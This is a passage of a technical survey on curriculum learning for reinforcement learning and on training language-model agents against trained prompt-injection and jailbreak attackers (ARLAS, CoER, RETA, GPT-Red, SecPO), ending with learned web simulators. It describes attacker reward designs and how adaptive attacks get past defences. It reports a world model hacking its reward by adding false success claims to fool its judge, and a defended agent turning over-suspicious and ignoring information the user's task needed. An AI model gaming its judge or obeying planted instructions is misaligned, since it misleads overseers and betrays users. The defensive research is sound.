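Positive value loss (PVL) counts only the steps where the student did better than predicted, even though the goal is to find levels where it does badly. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) can give a hard level a high score only after the student has had at least one good episode on it. Both scores also depend on the value model. For example, if the student always solves a maze but the model predicts 0.6 throughout, MaxMC is 0.4 even though the true regret is zero.

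Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the two estimates on a simulated robot that navigates using distance sensors. They collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates from 0% to 100%. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, $p(1-p)$, and correlated only slightly with the success rate $p$. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that many mastered levels also scored highly. The student therefore spends much of its training on levels it can already solve. This analysis used a single trained agent, so the correlations may be stronger or weaker elsewhere.

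Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability, runs the student on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest $p(1-p)$, and draws half of each training batch from them. To compare the methods, they tested each student on 10,000 generated solvable levels, then retested it on the ones where it did worst. On the robot task, all the methods had similar average success, but Sampling for Learnability did best on the hardest levels.

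Choosing levels by regret worked well when Rutherford and colleagues could calculate it. If each attempt scores 0 or 1, a solvable level has a regret of $1-p$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. A teacher that used $1-p$ to choose only from solvable levels matched Sampling for Learnability. When impossible levels were also available, this method did poorly because $1-p$ is highest for them. These results suggest that the weakness is in the estimates of regret, not in regret as an objective.

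Learnability works as a replacement only for deterministic tasks with a clear success or failure. Measuring $p$ also takes many extra episodes, which need little compute in a fast simulator but would need a lot for a language-model agent in a software sandbox.

### Regret that training can't reduce

A teacher that knows the regret exactly can still choose poor training environments. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze in which the student can't see whether the goal is on the left or the right. The correct choice earns 1 and the wrong one −1, so guessing earns 0 on average. The best policy for either version earns 1, so the student is left with a regret of 1 that training cannot remove.

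Suppose the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where success earns 0.9 and regret can't exceed 0.9. At equilibrium, the teacher chooses each of the two T-mazes half the time and never chooses an ordinary maze. The student meets the minimax-regret guarantee but may never learn to solve ordinary mazes.

Beukman and colleagues confirmed this in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The teacher can reveal or hide the answer, and hiding it multiplies the stakes by ten. Robust level replay with exact regret trained the student almost entirely on games with the answer hidden, and the student never learned to pull the correct lever when the answer was visible.

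Their remedy, ReMiDi, plays a series of games. After the first, it largely preserves the student's behaviour in the situations that the high-regret levels produce, then starts a new game with levels the student can tell apart from those. ReMiDi solved the lever game when the answer was visible. On a simulated four-legged robot, where some levels again had a hidden answer, it scored 257 when the robot had to walk normally, compared with −50 for robust level replay.

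Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce irreducible regret, which they acknowledge had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate to keep selecting levels with irreducible regret, so better estimates could make the problem worse. ReMiDi also needs to know which situations each set of levels can produce, which is impractical in many environments.

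Switching to learnability would only sometimes help. With the answer hidden, guessing among 64 levers succeeds 1.6% of the time, so learnability is low and the teacher would choose other environments. But guessing in the T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the highest possible learnability.

### Newer estimates of regret

One response to the poor estimates is to add information that the value model lacks. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, train a second model to predict the next state of the environment, and add its average error to PVL:

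$$\widehat{\text{Regret}}=\text{PVL}+\alpha\cdot\text{prediction error}.$$

TRACED argues that a student that can't predict the effects of its actions will misjudge what it could achieve. It also prioritizes levels that seem to help the student with other levels. If the estimated regret of the replayed levels falls after a round of training, all the levels used in that round get the same bonus, so you can't tell from a single round which of them helped.

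TRACED otherwise works like ACCEL. After 10,000 updates, its students' mean success rate on 12 unseen mazes was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and training took 6% longer. On much larger mazes, TRACED's students solved 27% after 10,000 updates and ACCEL's solved 20% after 20,000, but both figures are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way.

It isn't clear which change produces the gain. On the 12 mazes, success fell from 70% to 60% without the prediction error and to 50% without the bonus, but on a walking robot, removing the prediction error hurt more. Each comparison used five runs. Prediction error is also high when an environment is random, and in that case it doesn't indicate that the student could do better.

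*Maximised Negative Advantage*, from Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, looks for moments when the student lost ground. In a deterministic level, the best policy can always repeat the student's actions up to some step and then continue as the student normally would. The best possible return is therefore at least as high as the student's prospects at any point in the episode, which gives

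$$\text{Regret}\ge\max_t\Big[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^tV(s_t)\Big]-V(s_0).$$

Suppose the student's expected return is 0.5 at the start, rises to 0.9 when it finds a key, and drops to 0.1 after a wrong turn. The regret is then at least 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

This is a lower bound only if $V$ is exact. In practice $V$ is a learned estimate, so the method averages similar comparisons over stretches of different lengths throughout the episode. An impossible level could still get a high score if $V$ is too high, so the method sets the score to zero if the student has never solved the level. This also excludes solvable levels that the student has not yet solved.

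Mead and colleagues tested the score in mazes where the student may have to fetch a key and unlock a door. Few random mazes require this, and moving a single door can make a maze much harder, so small edits don't always cause small changes in regret. Level replay did extremely poorly with PVL or MaxMC, but with the new score it beat every earlier method. Sampling for Learnability also did poorly, possibly because it would mostly choose easier mazes. A maze the student solves 5% of the time has a regret of 0.95 but a learnability of only about 0.05.

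Their method, DEGen, also brought back the trained teacher. It builds each part of the maze only when the student is about to see it, so the teacher gets frequent rewards instead of one at the end. DEGen outperformed all the other methods in the key mazes, and its lead grew as the mazes got larger. However, the comparison is by number of student updates, not training time, and training with DEGen took about four times as long as with level replay.

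### Where language models come in

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, presents PAIRED as a forerunner of automatic environment construction for language models. So far, however, the language model has often been the teacher rather than the student, or has been absent. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025), the student is a small network trained with PPO. The method generates grid levels together with instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", which it encodes as small state machines. Most random pairs of level and instruction are impossible, for example because the instruction mentions an object that the level doesn't contain. Students trained on random pairs solved almost nothing, while those trained with level replay and ACCEL, adapted to choose the level and instruction together, did far better.

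Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, use a language model to write the levels. The student is again a network trained with PPO, and it plays Craftax, a survival game in which it gathers materials, makes tools and fights its way through dungeons. The teacher is Qwen3-235B, an existing language model that receives no further training. Each cycle works as follows:

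1. The software picks an earlier level that the student solves at least half the time, favouring high learnability.
2. Qwen3-235B reads a description of that level and the student's success rates, and describes a new level.
3. It turns the description into a Python program that sets the starting conditions, rules and goal.
4. A short test run removes programs that crash, and the student trains on the rest together with earlier levels and the full game.

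One early level gave the student workbenches and nearby materials for making iron armour. Once the student could make the armour reliably, the language model wrote a version without that help.

After two billion steps, the student's average return in the full game was 48.55. The best alternative, at 41.59, was the same student trained without a curriculum. Level replay and Sampling for Learnability scored no higher than that, but they could only choose among random seeds, which change the terrain and not the rules. Part of the new method's advantage therefore comes from its wider choice of levels. That wider choice wasn't enough by itself, since the return fell to 41.12 when the language model wasn't given the earlier level or the student's results. The return was 42.82 when the model could choose only the goal. Smaller language models also led to lower returns, 45.88 with 80 billion parameters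 and 44.38 with 30 billion.

The clearest gain was in late-game combat. The student defeated one type of enemy in 15% of episodes and another in 11%, while every alternative scored 0% on both. All methods had the same number of game steps, but this count excludes the language model's computation. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) builds a curriculum for Craftax without calling a language model.

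The next table shows what kind of system fills each role. For comparison, it includes GenEnv, which trains both an agent and a simulator that writes the agent's tasks.

| Method | What produces the levels | Student | Levels favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | Small trained network | Small network | High regret, estimated with a second student |
| Level replay | Random generator | Small network | Large errors in predicted return |
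| ACCEL, TRACED | Random edits to earlier levels | Small network | High estimated regret |
| MAESTRO | Random generator, with past students as opponents | Small network | High estimated regret |
| Dreaming in Code | Language model, not trained further | Small network | High learnability |
| GenEnv | Language model, trained | Language model | Success rate near 50% |

The two systems with a language model as teacher don't use regret, so the minimax-regret guarantee doesn't apply to them. Like other teachers that aim for middling success rates, both can favour levels whose outcome depends on luck. Mitsides and colleagues suggest also measuring how fast the success rate changes, which would lower the priority of such levels.

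## Training against an attacker that also learns

PAIRED rewards its teacher for building mazes that one student can solve and the other can't. A trained attacker can play a similar role for a language-model agent. The attacker is a second model that learns to write text that makes the agent misbehave, while the agent learns to do its job despite that text. Once the agent resists one kind of attack, the attacker gets no more reward for it and has to find another, so the training gets harder without anyone planning a curriculum.

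Researchers have built this game for indirect prompt injection and for harmful requests, in which the user is the attacker.

| | Prompt injection | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker writes | In content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page | In the user's own messages |
| What the defender should do | Ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task | Refuse, or answer safely |
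| What counts as a successful attack | The agent does what the attacker wanted, such as leaking a password | The reply gives forbidden help |
| Usual judge | Code that inspects the agent's actions | A language model |

### What each side sees and earns

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ARLAS, a method for agents that use web pages. The attacker reads the task, the current page and the agent's available actions, and adds text to the page at every step. The agent sees the altered page and invented private data, such as a password, that the attacker can't see. The attack succeeds if any of this data appears in the agent's actions.

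Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, let the attacker adapt within a single episode. It can write at several points, and before each attempt it sees what the agent has done so far and how its own earlier attempts went, though not the agent's private reasoning. The two designs give these rewards at the end of an episode:

| Outcome | ARLAS attacker | ARLAS agent | CoER attacker | CoER agent |
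|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Attack fails, agent completes the task | −1 | +1 | +0.05 | +1 |
| Attack fails, agent fails the task | −1 | −1 | +0.05 | −0.2 |

CoER's attacker gets the 0.05 only if its output was well formed. In both designs, a hijacked agent gets no credit for finishing the user's task, as in the earlier table of robustness outcomes.

In the last row, both sides lose a point, although Wang and colleagues call their game zero-sum. An agent that can't complete its task therefore gets no lower a reward if it also leaks the password. CoER makes a leak worse than a plain failure. This could lead the agent to do nothing and take a steady −0.2, but the penalties are mild enough to prevent that. If the agent completes its task safely with probability $p$ and gets hijacked with probability $h$, its average reward is $p-h-0.2(1-p-h)$, which is higher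 than −0.2 whenever $p$ is more than two-thirds of $h$. CoER's untrained model already met this condition under attack, with 39.6% safe completions and 41.3% successful attacks.

Both sides also need some early successes to learn from. ARLAS first trains both sides to imitate successful examples from 10,000 episodes played by larger models. CoER does the same, but only for its attacker.

### Cycling

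This training fails mainly when the attacker and the agent cycle through the same strategies without lasting improvement. Suppose there are two styles of attack, A and B, and an agent trained against one resists it 95% of the time but resists the other only 60% of the time. If the agent has just trained against A, an attacker trained against it will switch to B, which succeeds 40% of the time. The agent then trains against B and becomes weaker against A, so the attacker switches back. After a hundred rounds the agent is no safer than after the first, even though it learned to resist the latest attack in every round.

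To keep the agent from forgetting how to handle earlier attacks, ARLAS saves a copy of the attacker after each round of training. For each of the agent's training episodes, it draws an opponent uniformly at random from all the copies so far. The attacker trains only against the newest agent, because attacks that work only on outdated agents are of no use. The drawback of drawing opponents uniformly is that the agent gets little practice against new attacks. By the fifteenth round, the newest attacker appears in only about one episode in 15.

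Wang and colleagues trained Gemma3 12B and Qwen3 14B with GRPO in BrowserGym, a collection of simulated web tasks, whereas *AdvSim2Real* (2026) uses a world model of the web. They then tested agents and attackers from different stages of training against each other. Against any fixed attacker, later agents leaked less and completed more tasks. But when agent and attacker came from the same stage, attacks succeeded more often as training went on, so the attacker was improving faster than the agent. The final ARLAS agent was safer than the other agents against every attacker in the comparison. Without an attack, it did about as well as an agent trained only to complete tasks.

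The results on AgentDojo, which neither model had trained on, are much less impressive. For Gemma3 12B, attack success fell from 6.3% to 5.4%, and task completion under attack rose from 24.4% to 25.8%. For Qwen3 14B, attack success fell from 1.6% to 1.4%, and completion rose from 30.2% to 31.2%. When Gemma trained without the old attackers, attacks on it succeeded 6.6% of the time, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the population of old attackers is critical. But SPAG, a rival method they adapted to the same tasks, also pairs only the latest models, and it did as well as ARLAS, with 5.4% attack success and 26.2% completion. The AgentDojo results therefore don't show whether old attackers are needed.

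### CoER: past opponents for both sides

CoER keeps old agents as well as old attackers. An old agent may react differently to an attack, which gives the attacker more kinds of behaviour to learn from. Training mixes games between the two current models, games against saved models, fixed attacks, and tasks with no attack. Zhang and colleagues use PPO, with a separate value model for each side. When they trained only the agent, using fixed attacks, each GRPO step took seven to eight times as long as a PPO step.

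After this contest, the saved attackers attack two much stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the agent learns to imitate 5,760 episodes in which these models completed the task safely. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on seven groups of tasks from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn. "Safe completion" means the agent finished the task and the attack failed.

| Training | Completion, no attack | Attack success, fixed attacks | Attack success, adaptive attacks | Safe completion, adaptive attacks |
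|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Agent only, fixed attacks, GRPO | 78.8% | 6.2% | 39.8% | 36.9% |
| Agent only, fixed attacks, PPO | 75.6% | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Both sides, latest opponents only | 80.0% | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Both sides, with past opponents | 79.2% | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Same, then imitation (full CoER) | 80.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

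Including past opponents in training lowered adaptive attack success by only 2.4 points. The paper's ranges come from testing the same trained models three times, so they don't show how much the result would vary if training were repeated. In a separate comparison, keeping past opponents for both sides gave 54.1% safe completion, compared with 51.7% with none and 52–53% with past opponents for only one side. These results are consistent with the theory, but the differences are too small to establish with one run per setting.

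The imitation stage looks far more effective, since it cut attack success from 25.8% to 0.2%. Copying safe episodes that the stronger models had produced under ordinary attacks lowered attack success to 15.0% even for the untrained model, and copying episodes collected under the trained attackers lowered it to 6.0%. Only adversarial training combined with these harder episodes brought it close to zero.

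On AgentLAB, another benchmark, GPT-5.4 wrote the adaptive attacks. They succeeded 37.4% of the time against the untrained model, 15.8% after the contest and 14.1% after imitation. This time most of the improvement came from the contest, and the final rate was far above the 0.2% in the main test. The likely reason is that the main test resembles the training, since CoER's own attackers produced the episodes for the imitation stage and share a base model with the agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker built on another model might find weaknesses that theirs misses.

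### Attackers that repeat one trick

An attacker can also stop exploring, because reinforcement learning makes any attack that works more probable. The attacker may then settle on variations of a single trick, which the agent learns to recognise. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this in a pilot study in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They trained an agent on attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker, most of which followed two patterns. The success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

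Their method, RETA, rewards the attacker for variety. A language model describes the strategy behind each attack, and an algorithm breaks the descriptions down into a small set of recurring elements. A judge then scores from 1 to 5 how well the known elements explain a new attack. With $E$ as that score, the attacker's bonus is

$$r_{\text{div}}=1-\frac{E-1}{4},$$

so a familiar trick earns no bonus and an entirely new one earns 1. Every 50 training steps, RETA recomputes the elements to include successful attacks that scored 1 or 2, and these strategies stop earning much bonus.

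RETA trains the attacker and the agent separately. The attacker first practises on a frozen, undefended model, and the software saves every attack that works. The agent then trains on the saved attacks. This rules out cycling, because the agent's opponent never changes, but the attacker also never has to find a way past the improved agent. During training, the agent must write down how its next action follows from the user's request, and a judge rewards it for doing so.

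He and colleagues trained on AgentDyn and tested on AgentDojo with six adaptive attacks:

| Model and defence | Attack success | Completion under attack | Completion, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, RETA | 2.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 14.2% | 47.1% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 5.0% | 47.9% | 46.4% |
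| Llama-3.1-8B, RETA | 3.8% | 49.2% | 45.4% |

Meta-SecAlign is an earlier defence that trains a model on simple, fixed attacks. RETA is clearly safer than Meta-SecAlign on Qwen3-4B, but its task completion rate under attack is 13 points lower. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in safety is nine successful attacks versus 12, out of 240. Each adaptive attack ran on only 40 cases because its search takes so much computation.

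The effect of the variety bonus is uncertain. He et al. trained a fresh agent on the attacks from each 50-step period and tested it on an unseen type of attack. With the bonus, attack success fell from 50% for the agent trained on the first period's attacks to 20% for the agent trained on the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. Although the rates moved in opposite directions, they ended only five percentage points apart.

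After RETA training, some agents still correctly wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. This failure resembles the credit problem in GRPO, because a single score for the whole episode doesn't separate the correct reasoning from the wrong action. *SecOPD* (2026) raises a similar objection about responses that do both the user's task and the attacker's, where one score for the whole response can't show which part to change. Other RETA agents became too suspicious and ignored information that the user's task required.

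### Several rewards at once

RETA's agent earns separate rewards for resisting the attack, completing the task and reasoning properly. Adding these rewards together before applying GRPO hides which ones the agent earned. Suppose that in a group of eight episodes, seven resist the attack, and three of those also complete the task. The eighth is hijacked but completes the task. If resisting and completing each earn 1, the hijacked episode gets the same total from these two rewards as the four that resisted without completing the task.

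| Episode | Advantage from the summed reward | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Resists and completes the task | +1.29 | +0.38 + 1.00 = +1.38 |
| Resists but fails the task | −0.77 | +0.38 − 1.00 = −0.62 |
| Hijacked but completes the task | −0.77 | −2.65 + 1.00 = −1.65 |

GRPO treats the hijacked episode the same as a harmless failure. RETA uses a variant called GDPO, which normalises each reward within the group before combining them, so the rare hijacking stands out. GDPO then rescales the totals across the batch. In a comparison of four algorithms, one unseen type of attack succeeded 2.4% of the time after training with GDPO and 5.6% to 8.8% with the others. A drawback of separate rewards is that an idle agent keeps collecting the one for resistance, which may have contributed to RETA's excessive suspicion.

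In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) use GDPO to train both the attacker and the defender. Language-model judges supply the rewards, which are normalised separately so that none dominates. The attacker first trains alone, on single-message attacks and then on attacks spread over a conversation, before attacker and defender take turns updating. They report that the resulting attacks transfer to other models, and that the defenders reach competitive safety while keeping their general usefulness. They also found that GRPO tends to reduce the variety of attacks as training proceeds, the same problem that RETA's bonus addresses.

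### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed to train models to handle harmful requests, uses one model as both attacker and defender. The model writes an attack, then answers it, and a reward model decides which role won. In each role, the model reasons privately before it writes. Since the two roles share weights, the attacker always faces the newest defender, and no second model needs to be stored. Liu and colleagues mainly argue that attackers trained against a frozen model specialize in weaknesses that the next version no longer has.

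Sharing the weights also has drawbacks. The attacker is limited to attacks that the defender's own model can produce, and anyone who obtains the finished model also gets a trained attacker. *MAGIC* (2026), which also deals with harmful requests, uses separate agents for the two roles. One rewrites requests to disguise them, and the other learns to recognise and refuse them.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't make it a useful agent under prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues tested *MAGIC*'s defender on their tool-use tasks. It completed 25.5% of tasks without an attack, and adaptive attacks succeeded 18.6% of the time. Attacks on another defender trained against harmful requests succeeded only 2.4% of the time, but it completed only 7.6% of tasks. Both models were older and weaker than Qwen3.5-9B, so lack of ability probably explains much of their low completion rates and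 perhaps some of their apparent safety.

### GPT-Red

The largest published project of this kind is OpenAI's GPT-Red, an attacker announced in July 2026 and trained starting from the weights of GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models, according to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's earlier post about its browser agent, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), also described an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

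The training environments are mostly ordinary agent tasks that the researchers converted, including web research, email and calendars, calls to software tools, and coding. In each episode, the software picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker, GPT-Red, and a place where GPT-Red may write, usually a single tool result or a few unimportant files. GPT-Red can test draft attacks on the defender a limited number of times and revise them before submitting a final version. If the attack breaks the rules, for example by altering something a real outsider couldn't reach, GPT-Red receives no reward. Otherwise, the software inserts the attack into the defender's task, lets the defender continue, and checks whether the attack worked and whether the defender finished its job.

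Early versions of GPT-Red trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so that it had to look for each one's weaknesses. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. ARLAS instead uses a variety of attackers to protect the defender from forgetting.

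Wallace and colleagues also ran a smaller controlled experiment, which provides the best evidence that defenders benefit when the attacker learns too. They compared defenders trained against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. Defenders in the last group improved fastest and were the most robust on held-out tests.

GPT-Red then generated attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. The headline result in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's post about the project, is that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on the hardest direct-injection benchmark as the best production model of four months earlier. In a *direct* injection, the attack comes in a message from the user or developer and tries to override instructions with higher authority. The sixfold figure therefore doesn't measure resistance to planted text in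 emails or web pages. Some of the other results do:

- In a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found successful attacks on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. Its average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%.
- GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, and the researchers kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out whole datasets and all coding tasks. Across these tests, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.
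- It resisted all the human-written attacks from the contest, apart from one that the grader had marked wrongly.

According to the post, GPT-5.6 Sol also fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The held-out tests show that such failure rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks, though grading errors in those tests keep any model from reaching 100%.

Outsiders can attack the released model but can't repeat these measurements, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house to prevent misuse and the benchmark behind the sixfold claim is internal. The post gives the ratio without the two failure rates, so a reader can't tell whether failures fell from 30% to 5% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. OpenAI also says, without figures, that ordinary abilities were unaffected and that the model doesn't refuse too much. There is no GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks to show how much of the gain is due to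 them. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for several previous models, so the older model in the comparison may have benefited as well.

### Corrupting the context

In Guided Adversarial Self-Play, the adversary corrupts the model's context instead of giving it orders. Learning to ignore planted instructions therefore does little to protect an agent. If a page gives a false price, for example, the agent has to notice that something is wrong and recover. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) includes misinformation among its six types of attack, along with direct and indirect injection. It trains both sides with GRPO, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward.

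Under that payoff, an attacker can gain by making the task unsolvable, as with the impossible maze, because the defender's reward in *AgentSafeEvo* depends partly on completing the task. The attacker could, for example, remove the only correct figure from a document. OpenAI guards against this in some of GPT-Red's tasks by requiring that any image the attacker replaces in a document still contain the facts that the user's task requires.

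### Why the test attacker has to adapt

Most benchmarks of prompt injection contain a fixed list of attacks, written before the defence existed. A model can learn to recognise their style without learning to resist attacks in general. In CoER's table, for example, training with GRPO on fixed attacks cut their success rate from 13.1% to 6.2%, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 39.8% of the time, almost as often as before. A real attacker can try something else when an attack fails, so the success rate of adaptive attacks is the relevant one.

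In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap. After they trained Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign's method, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 2.2% of the time. An attacker allowed up to 800 attempts per task, which it could improve as it went, succeeded on 78.8% of tasks, barely less than the 81.3% for the undefended model.

He and colleagues made a similar comparison for seven defences on Qwen3-4B. On average, the most successful fixed attack worked 21.7% of the time and the most successful adaptive one 41.8%. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because the adaptive attacks ran only on 40 cases where the undefended model was already vulnerable, while the fixed attacks ran on all 420.

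Results also have to include the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-q)^k$. At 0.05% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 800 attempts is 33%. Real attempts aren't independent, and some tasks may be impossible to attack, but a failure rate per attempt still can't be compared directly with a failure rate per task. For CoER, attack success rose from 0.25% with one attempt to 5.0% with eight attempts spread over four saved attackers.

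Even an adaptive test gives only a lower bound on the danger, because a failed search shows only that one method with one budget found nothing. The most informative attackers differ from the ones used in training, as GPT-5.4 did in CoER's test on AgentLAB.

### SecPO: searching for attacks instead of training an attacker

Chen and colleagues get strong results without using reinforcement learning for either the attacker or the defender. For each training example, an existing language model proposes eight attacks, the current version of the defended model responds to them, and a judge scores the responses. The best attack is the starting point for the next round, so the attacker adapts to the defender without any change to its weights. After 30 rounds and 240 attempts, the defended model trains on the best attack.

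The training itself uses pairs of responses. The good response, $y_w$, does what the user asked, and the bad one, $y_l$, does what the attacker asked. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}(m),\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)},$$

where $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the input with the attack, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the original, undefended model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard method that Meta-SecAlign uses, $x$ is also the attacked input. The loss then measures progress from the behaviour of a model that falls for the attack, and it keeps the new model near that behaviour. SecPO changes one thing, setting $x$ to the same input *without* the attack. The reference is now what the original model would have done if nobody had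 interfered.

The change affects how long the model keeps learning from an example. The size of each update is proportional to $\operatorname{sigmoid}(-m)$, which shrinks as $m$ grows. Suppose an attack shifts the original model's preference towards the bad response by 40 in log-probability, and $\beta$ is 0.1. SecPO's $m$ is then always 4 lower than DPO's. When DPO's $m$ reaches 4, its updates have a weight of 0.018 and learning has nearly stopped, while SecPO's $m$ is zero and its updates have a weight of 0.5, about 28 times as large. SecPO does not increase the update size in this way for attacks that never fooled the original model.

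Training on searched attacks cut adaptive attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and the new loss cut it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with DPO. The search ran against Llama-3.1-8B and took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 GPUs. Chen and colleagues then reused the attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B without a new search. On AgentDojo, attack success with 800 attempts per task fell to 8.8%, or seven of 80 tasks, and task completion without an attack was 90.7%, compared with 89.7% before. On DTaP-Bench, a harder set of agent tasks with fixed attacks, attack success fell from 50.8% to 7.6%, and task completion under attack rose from 65.8% to 74.5%.

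An attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which was not used in SecPO's training, did no better against SecPO. On a set of instruction-following tasks, it succeeded on 94.0% of examples against Meta-SecAlign and 1.8% against SecPO. The next table summarizes the main results.

| Method | Model | Test | Attack success, before → after | Completion without attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
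| ARLAS | Gemma3 12B | AgentDojo's own attacks | 6.3% → 5.4% | No AgentDojo figure |
| CoER | Qwen3.5-9B | Adaptive attacker from the same project | 41.3% → 0.2% | 77.9% → 80.5% |
| RETA | Qwen3-4B | Six adaptive attacks, 40 cases each | 32.1% → 2.9% | 61.9% → 60.8% |
| SecPO | Qwen3.6-27B | Adaptive attacker, 800 attempts on each of 80 cases | 81.3% → 8.8% | 89.7% → 90.7% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because SecPO's 8.8% comes from a much more persistent attacker than CoER's 0.2%. But they show that large reductions are possible without giving up ordinary usefulness, and that the attacker doesn't have to learn alongside the defender. RETA's attacker faced a frozen model, and the attacks used to protect Qwen3.6-27B came from a search against a different model. Nobody has compared trained and searching attackers on the same defender with equal resources. Chen and colleagues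 call trained attackers almost infeasible outside the leading labs, but CoER came from a university.

SecPO also depends on the surrounding software to put untrusted text in a separate, labelled type of message. The agent learns to ignore any instructions in these messages. The method doesn't cover cases where the agent has to decide for itself whether to trust a text, or where the user wants it to follow instructions in a document.

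## Training in learned simulators and testing in real software

An attacker training against an agent needs pages to attack, and those pages must respond to the agent's actions. Building a working website for every new task and attack takes a lot of engineering. A world model, usually a language model, avoids this work by generating each new page from the task, the earlier pages and the agent's latest action. It can therefore produce pages for any task or attack that someone can describe, including pages that no real website would show.

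### Why agents train on predicted pages

*WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulator of the open web because real websites load slowly, limit how many requests a visitor can make and often block automated visitors, and because some actions, such as submitting a payment, are irreversible. The simulator models have 8 to 32 billion parameters and learned from 1.06 million trajectories, built largely from recordings of crawlers and agents on real sites. The researchers used the simulator to generate 8,000 episodes, and an 8-billion-parameter agent trained to imitate them gained about 11 points on WebArena.

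But a simulator can invent values, for example by filling a form field with a number the agent never typed. It can also treat a malformed command as though it had worked. This may be partly due to the training data. Xiao and colleagues deleted steps after which the page didn't change, since these often came from network delays, but that probably also removed many examples of failed commands. Because there is no real program whose final state a script could inspect, a language model usually has to judge whether the agent succeeded, and it makes mistakes too.

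### Qwen-AgentWorld: better simulation

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained world models for seven kinds of environment, including command lines, search engines, software tools and phone screens. To measure simulation quality, they recorded strong agents in real environments and asked each world model to predict what the environment had returned. GPT-5.2 compared 2,170 predictions with the real output on five criteria, such as factual accuracy.

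Training raised the larger model's score from 54.7 to 58.7 out of 100, and the smaller one's from 47.7 to 56.4. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 58.3, only 0.4 points below the larger model. No model reached 38 on search, where a good prediction requires knowing what is on the web.

The world model also learned to hack its reward during reinforcement learning. It added claims to its predictions that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct. These claims raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate, so the researchers checked part of the output with fixed code.

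### Qwen-AgentWorld: better agents

A better simulation score doesn't show that agents learn more from the simulator. Zuo and colleagues tested this separately by training 35-billion-parameter agents in simulated environments and evaluating them on other tasks in real ones.

| Training environment | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and coding work, simulated by Qwen3.6-Plus | Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 66.7 |
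| Same, simulated by Qwen-AgentWorld | Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Office and coding work, simulated by Qwen3.6-Plus | QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 47.8 |
| Same, simulated by Qwen-AgentWorld | QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 55.0 |
| Software tools, no special instructions | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| Software tools, with instructions to the simulator | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 36.1 |
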